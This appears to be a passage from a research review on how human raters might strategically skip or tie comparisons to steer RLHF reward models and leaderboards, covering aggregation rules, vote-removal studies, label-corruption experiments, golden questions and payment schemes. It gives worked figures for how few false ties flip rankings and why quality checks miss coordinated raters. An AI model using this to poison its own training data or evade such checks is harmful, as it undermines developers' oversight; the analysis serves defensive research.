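The most direct remedy is to require raters to choose one answer from every pair. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that a rater who sees no difference between two answers picks at random, so forcing a choice distorts less than it might seem. But a tired rater who clicks at random looks the same as an indifferent one, and the random clicks shrink the estimated weights towards zero.

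A developer could instead require a minimum number of judgements from each rater. The minimum should apply to each feature separately, because a thousand comparisons may include only ten in which the responses differ in length. Excluding raters who miss the minimum should not give anyone a reason to skip comparisons, because removing an honest rater's weight can never move the median closer to what that rater wants. This is the participation property again, and *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) gives the extra conditions under which strategyproof grading rules satisfy it. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) extends median-type rules to electorates of varying size and considers the same property.

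Requiring a minimum number of raters per feature is a worse idea. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) examines rules that a blockchain community used to divide money among projects. A plain median rule satisfied participation, but a median rule with a quorum did not, because one small vote could lift a project over the quorum and release a large sum that the voter did not want it to have. A reward model with a quorum would have the same weakness. Suppose the developer neither rewards nor penalizes length until 50 raters have judged it, and most of the first 49 want longer answers. A fiftieth rater who wants shorter answers does better not to judge length, because doing so would meet the quorum and lead the model to reward longer answers.

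When a rater skips a pair, the developer can also replace it with another whose responses differ in the same features, so that skipping no longer changes which features the rater's data cover. This makes it easy to notice a rater who keeps skipping pairs about one feature.

Another option is to limit the effect of each comparison. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) describes the scoring method behind Tournesol, a video comparison platform that fits scores for each user and then combines them. If judgements lie on a bounded scale, adding or removing one comparison changes a user's scores by at most a fixed amount. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves a similar limit for a method that also uses ratings, and notes that stronger regularisation, which pulls scores towards their starting values, tightens the limit but makes the scores fit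 the data less well. These limits apply to each comparison, so a rater who skips hundreds of them can still have a large effect.

### Later work on strategyproof training

Wojtowicz and colleagues do not dispute the median method and see their work as addressing a different part of the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues address the noise in estimating preferences from labels, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer already knows each rater's preferences and ask which ways of combining them are strategyproof. They do not need the box assumption, because they evaluate the system by its choices within pairs. In their framework, the box is the special case in which every pair differs in only one feature, and majority voting on each query then gives the same directions as the median. Their experiments did not include the median.

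*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites the paper for its trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the trained system. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead has a platform collect feedback over many rounds and adjust each worker's weight. It calls a mechanism truthful if honest feedback earns a worker more long-term influence or payment than misreporting. Such a scheme can use a worker's record over time, which a median over a fixed dataset cannot, but it assumes that workers care about their influence and pay. A rater who cares mainly about how the trained system behaves might accept less pay to change that behavior.

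## Whether raters hold judgements back on purpose, and how much it changes results

Under most of the rules above, a rater can sometimes gain by withholding a judgement. How much a developer should worry depends on whether raters do this and how many missing judgements it takes to change a fitted model.

### Why raters leave comparisons blank

No study appears to have documented paid annotators withholding judgements to steer a model. Research on strategic raters consists of proofs and of simulations in which the researchers write the dishonest reports.

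People misreport when they have a stake in the result and understand how responses are counted. Fleisig and colleagues cite research finding that voters in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections, have voted strategically with success. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020), a study of peer assessment, set out to record strategic rankings from 55 people in a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers explained the aggregation rule, told participants that their first opponents were honest bots, and reported after each of the first four rounds whether their strategy had helped, whereas annotators get no such instruction or feedback.

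For annotators, the evidence points to more ordinary explanations than deliberate withholding. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many responses are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative. They looked for near-identical items that the same person had rated twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

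The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had given the same answer clearly different scores. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. They relied heavily on the content of the prompt to do this, so the sorting is weak evidence about what the raters were thinking. It also covers only inconsistent cases and uses ratings, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. Inattention does not seem to explain all the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

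If people like these had a skip button, many would presumably use it honestly, because they have no opinion on B against C to withhold. Honest skipping can still shift the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If the less consistent raters skipped more often, the remaining judgements would be stricter without anyone intending it.

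Ties in the Arena data that Tang and colleagues examined also look mostly honest. They were more common on easy and objective questions, and a manipulator would usually do better to pick a winner.

Tiredness and distress may matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that hard working conditions change what raters prefer. If s is the rater's state, the reward model learns from an average over states:

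$$\bar{p}(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Suppose rested raters score one answer a point above another, and strained raters score it half a point below. If each state supplies half the judgements, the first answer wins 55% of the time and the reward model learns a gap of 0.22 points. A large dataset averages out passing moods that differ from rater to rater, but not lasting strain that pushes most raters the same way.

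Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strain distorts raters' preferences and propose a way to test this. They acknowledge that most public evidence on strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation. Strain could also cause blanks, since tired raters may skip the longest answers and distressed raters the most upsetting ones. These blanks would fall on particular kinds of answers, much as strategic ones do.

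Existing data can't show which explanation is right. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and they seldom record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier. An experiment could help distinguish the explanations by giving the same raters the same pairs twice, once in a session whose answers they know will train a model and once in a practice session. Indifferent raters should skip the same pairs both times. Tired raters should skip more as either session goes on. Strategic raters should skip more in the session used for training, especially on pairs where an honest answer would help their favourite's closest rival.

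### What a rater would need to know

In the 100-rater example, the 48 raters know that A exists when they judge B against C. But many annotation projects show each rater one pair per prompt, so a rater who sees B and C may never see A. To gain by leaving a comparison blank, this rater would have to think about types of answers, for instance by skipping comparisons between moderate and long answers in the hope that the model will learn to write short ones.

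The rater would also need a rough idea of what the others prefer and how the developer treats blanks. The same 48 blanks put A first under half credit, but C first if the developer deletes them and weights every pair equally. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that voters may have less reason to manipulate when they lack this information. However, the neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained to vote strategically could exploit the Borda count with quite limited information.

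Many raters probably don't track their own judgements closely enough to hold some back strategically. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific to compare pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. For four of each participant's comparisons, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some defended the rejected answer in detail. However, these participants had no stake in any model, and someone who joined a project to influence it might be more alert.

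Raters sometimes consider more than the answers in front of them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do also changed which of its behaviours they preferred. A rater who thinks about what the system will do after training is closer to trying to steer it, but the study does not show that anyone misreported a preference.

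### How few votes change a leaderboard

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, estimated how few votes they would have to remove from a public leaderboard to change the model in first place. They used a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. The refit confirms each reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes, so the true minimum may be lower.

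| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (then Chatbot Arena) | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena (then Chatbot Arena) | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing the two Arena votes swapped the ranks of two preview versions of GPT-4. One of them had lost both votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising losses like these have the most influence. When a chatbot loses a comparison that the Bradley–Terry model gave it a 95% chance of winning, removing that loss raises its score about twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent.

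Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so the top two may be further apart in score. Across the datasets, rankings tend to be easy to reverse when the gaps between scores are small.

If a leaderboard ignores skipped votes, skipping a vote has the same effect as removing it. But Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove after seeing all of them, and could remove anyone's, whereas a strategic voter can withhold only their own and knows much less. The result therefore mainly shows that the top models were so close that two visitors could have accidentally changed first place by losing interest and not voting.

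Fleisig and colleagues ran simulations on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, adding votes to lift one chosen model. With up to 10,000 added votes, about 10% of the total, models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Fewer than 2,000 votes were enough for a rise of two or three places. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move. The simulations assume that a manipulator can tell which model wrote each anonymous answer, and the researchers did not try this on the live site.

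The number of votes needed to raise a model's rank grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so a rise of two or three places might take up to 100,000. Taking first place may require far fewer when the leaders are close. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

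Fleisig and colleagues did not measure the effect of abstaining by itself. In their closest experiment, they added comparisons only on a type of prompt that suited the chosen model and kept the honest results, which raised models by up to 15 places. Selective skipping similarly changes the mix of comparisons while leaving each remaining vote honest. To limit skipping, they recommend that leaderboards stop visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting.

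### From a leaderboard to a reward model

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, so its leaderboard is vulnerable to strategic ties, as is a reward model that uses half credit. But a leaderboard gives each chatbot one score based on thousands of votes. A reward model usually trains on one judgement per pair and has to score answers that no rater has seen. That judgement decides the label for its own pair but has little effect on other prompts unless many similar judgements agree with it.

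Raters can therefore steer a reward model only through patterns that repeat across prompts. Suppose A, B and C in the 100-rater example are three styles of answer, and the reward model learns one score for each. A project collects 10,000 judgements on each pair of styles. B's total win share starts 0.04 ahead of A's, and under half credit each false tie between B and C moves 0.00005 from B to C, so 801 false ties, or 2.7% of the 30,000 judgements, put A first. Doubling the number of judgements would double the number of false ties needed, as on the leaderboards.

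A reward model is in some ways more stable than a leaderboard. Leaderboard readers care about rank, which a tiny change in score can alter, but a tiny change in an answer's score has little effect on the trained system unless training amplifies it heavily. The two-vote result also depends on the Bradley–Terry fit having a single best solution. A neural network has many nearly equivalent solutions, and retraining it from a different random start may change its scores more than removing two votes would.

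Visitors to a leaderboard choose their own prompts and can leave a pair unjudged, and a company with a model on the list has an obvious motive to recruit them. A paid annotator, by contrast, judges assigned pairs under a known account. Chat application users are closer to leaderboard visitors, because they choose what to ask and when to give feedback.

### Training on corrupted labels

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model on data from which raters strategically withheld judgements. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt the labels.

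Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the comparisons. Wu measured accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher) and the average gap between the two scores. The smaller model's gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 33% were wrong. Accuracy changed much less, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of the labels wrong.

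On average, swapping a random share q of the labels multiplies each win share's distance from one half by 1 − 2q, and replacing a random share t with half-credit ties multiplies it by 1 − t. Swapping 16% of the labels therefore has the same average effect as replacing about 33% with random ties. Random blanks that the developer deletes only make the dataset smaller.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs have them. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps, the model learned nearly as well as before. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps almost destroyed what it had learned, and the smaller model changed its preferred answer on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for the wide-gap swaps. Honest raters mostly leave close pairs blank, but a blank removes a judgement without reversing it, so it should do much less damage. Strategic blanks can fall entirely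 outside the close pairs, as they do in the 100-rater example.

Wu also tested the effect of relying on a corrupted reward model. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, the corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored that choice. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the choice was no better than a random answer. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

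Other researchers report similar resistance to random errors. Afsharrad and colleagues found that average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were random, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human judgements in HH-RLHF are noisy, yet developers have trained useful reward models on that dataset.

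None of this shows that a reward model would resist strategic omission, because random errors largely cancel out while strategic blanks all shift the result in the same direction. Strategic blanks would also be harder to detect, because a developer usually tests a reward model on held-out judgements from the same raters. If all 48 raters who like A best skip B against C and the developer deletes the blanks, their judgements are missing from the test set too. The remaining raters prefer C to B by 40 to 12, so a model that wrongly ranks C above B matches 77% of the test judgements on that pair.

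Developers can miss much larger problems than this. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that nobody found until someone inspected the data by hand months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Managing the raters and keeping the rule

Some developers might reasonably reply that the rule is fine and they should manage raters better. A common tool is the golden question, an item with a known answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that pays a basic wage plus a bonus for doing well enough on such questions. In one version of the model, a rater reads a comparison properly with some probability and otherwise answers at random. The rater chooses how hard to work by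 weighing pay against effort.

The theory implies that golden questions need nearly certain answers, since otherwise a careful rater with an unusual view looks like a careless one. They also need to look like ordinary questions, so that raters can't save their effort for them. To find suitable questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues picked the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model agreed with human judgements on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

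An experiment with 90 Prolific annotators compared disguised golden questions with openly marked ones, such as an instruction to select the first option. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger with the disguised questions. This shows that disguised questions are better at finding careless raters, but it is less clear evidence that they make raters more careful.

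Someone who clicks at random has about a 0.1% chance of getting ten golden questions right, and someone who reads only half of the comparisons has about a 6% chance. A strategic rater passes easily, because almost everyone agrees on the answers to golden questions and the 48 raters have no reason to misreport those. They withhold judgement only on contested pairs such as B against C, which can't serve as golden questions because nobody can mark the answer wrong.

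Consistency checks can also miss strategic raters, because a rater who always skips the same kind of comparison is perfectly consistent. Removing inconsistent raters could increase a strategic group's influence, because it leaves fewer honest judgements to outweigh theirs. If a consistency check removed a quarter of each of the three groups in the 100-rater example, seven false ties, rather than nine, would be enough to put A first.

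Hao and Duan propose rewarding honest raters with influence. In each of a series of rounds, every rater reports a probability q that one answer is better. The platform trains on a weighted average of the reports, releases the system to customers and observes which answer they prefer. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{the rater's average squared error})$$

where α sets how fast inaccurate raters lose weight. Suppose a rater thinks customers will prefer the first answer with probability P. The expected squared error is

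$$P(1-q)^2 + (1-P)q^2 = (q-P)^2 + P(1-P)$$

which is smallest when q equals P. Exaggeration therefore costs influence. A rater who thinks the chance is 60% expects an error of 0.24 by reporting that honestly and 0.40 by reporting certainty.

Hao and Duan prove that the system's average loss, compared with following the most accurate rater, shrinks towards zero over time, but that it does not under a plain average of the reports. They tested the method only with simulated raters and random preferences.

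The scheme has no skip option. If the platform added one and averaged the error over answered pairs only, raters could protect their weight by skipping close pairs. A 50–50 pair has an expected error of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for a pair on which the rater is 95% sure. Counting a skip as a report of one half avoids this, because the skip then has an error of 0.25 whatever customers prefer, and an honest report never has a higher expected error.

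Like the mobile-crowdsourcing scheme described earlier, this one assumes that raters want influence for its own sake. A rater who wants the system to write short answers could predict customers' preferences honestly for many rounds, build up weight, and then use it to misreport on the comparisons that matter. The scheme also treats a rater's preference as a forecast of what customers want. An honest rater with a minority taste would lose weight for reporting it. (Hao and Duan find that the median is not truthful either, but their raters want the system to select their own report, whereas the median method described earlier assumes that they want a system they like.)

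Other payment schemes need no later check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes methods that can elicit truthful opinions when nobody can immediately observe the right answer. One family, output agreement, rewards a rater for matching another. A crude version would give the 40 raters who prefer C to B in the 100-rater example a reason to lie, because answering B would match a randomly chosen rater about 60% of the time.

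One form of payment does suit people who care how the model behaves. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as departments of a company, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and its reward model. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total reported value, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and charges each group for the loss its presence causes the others.

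A simple case without the penalty shows why a department doesn't benefit from lying. One department values a concise model at 3 more than a detailed one, and another values the detailed model at 2 more. The provider trains the concise model and charges the first department 2. If the second department falsely reports a difference of 4, it gets the detailed model but pays 3 for something worth 2 to it.

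Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting. They tested this, and the effect of adding payments, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using two simulated groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. A group got a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group, but with payments, honest reporting was best in every case. Computing the exact payments requires retraining the system without each group in turn, so they suggest approximations that need less computation.

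This arrangement is hard to apply to annotators. It would charge workers for their influence when the developer is supposed to be paying them. A project with 1,000 raters would also need 1,000 extra training runs or a good approximation. Finally, each participant must report a complete reward model, so the arrangement doesn't cover someone who judges a few hundred pairs and skips some of them.

Paying raters for every comparison they complete is much simpler and would reduce blanks. But it would also encourage careless raters to click at random, and strategic raters might reverse a preference instead of skipping the comparison, which does more damage.

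A modest bonus is probably enough to deter a lone rater who mildly prefers one style of answer. In the three-style example, a rater who supplies one-thousandth of the judgements and marks every comparison between B and C as a tie narrows B's lead over A by about 0.0007 points. Even with strong training, that changes the odds between the two answers by less than 4%. An organised group is harder to deter, because each member can expect the others to act as well and may care more about the model than about the pay.
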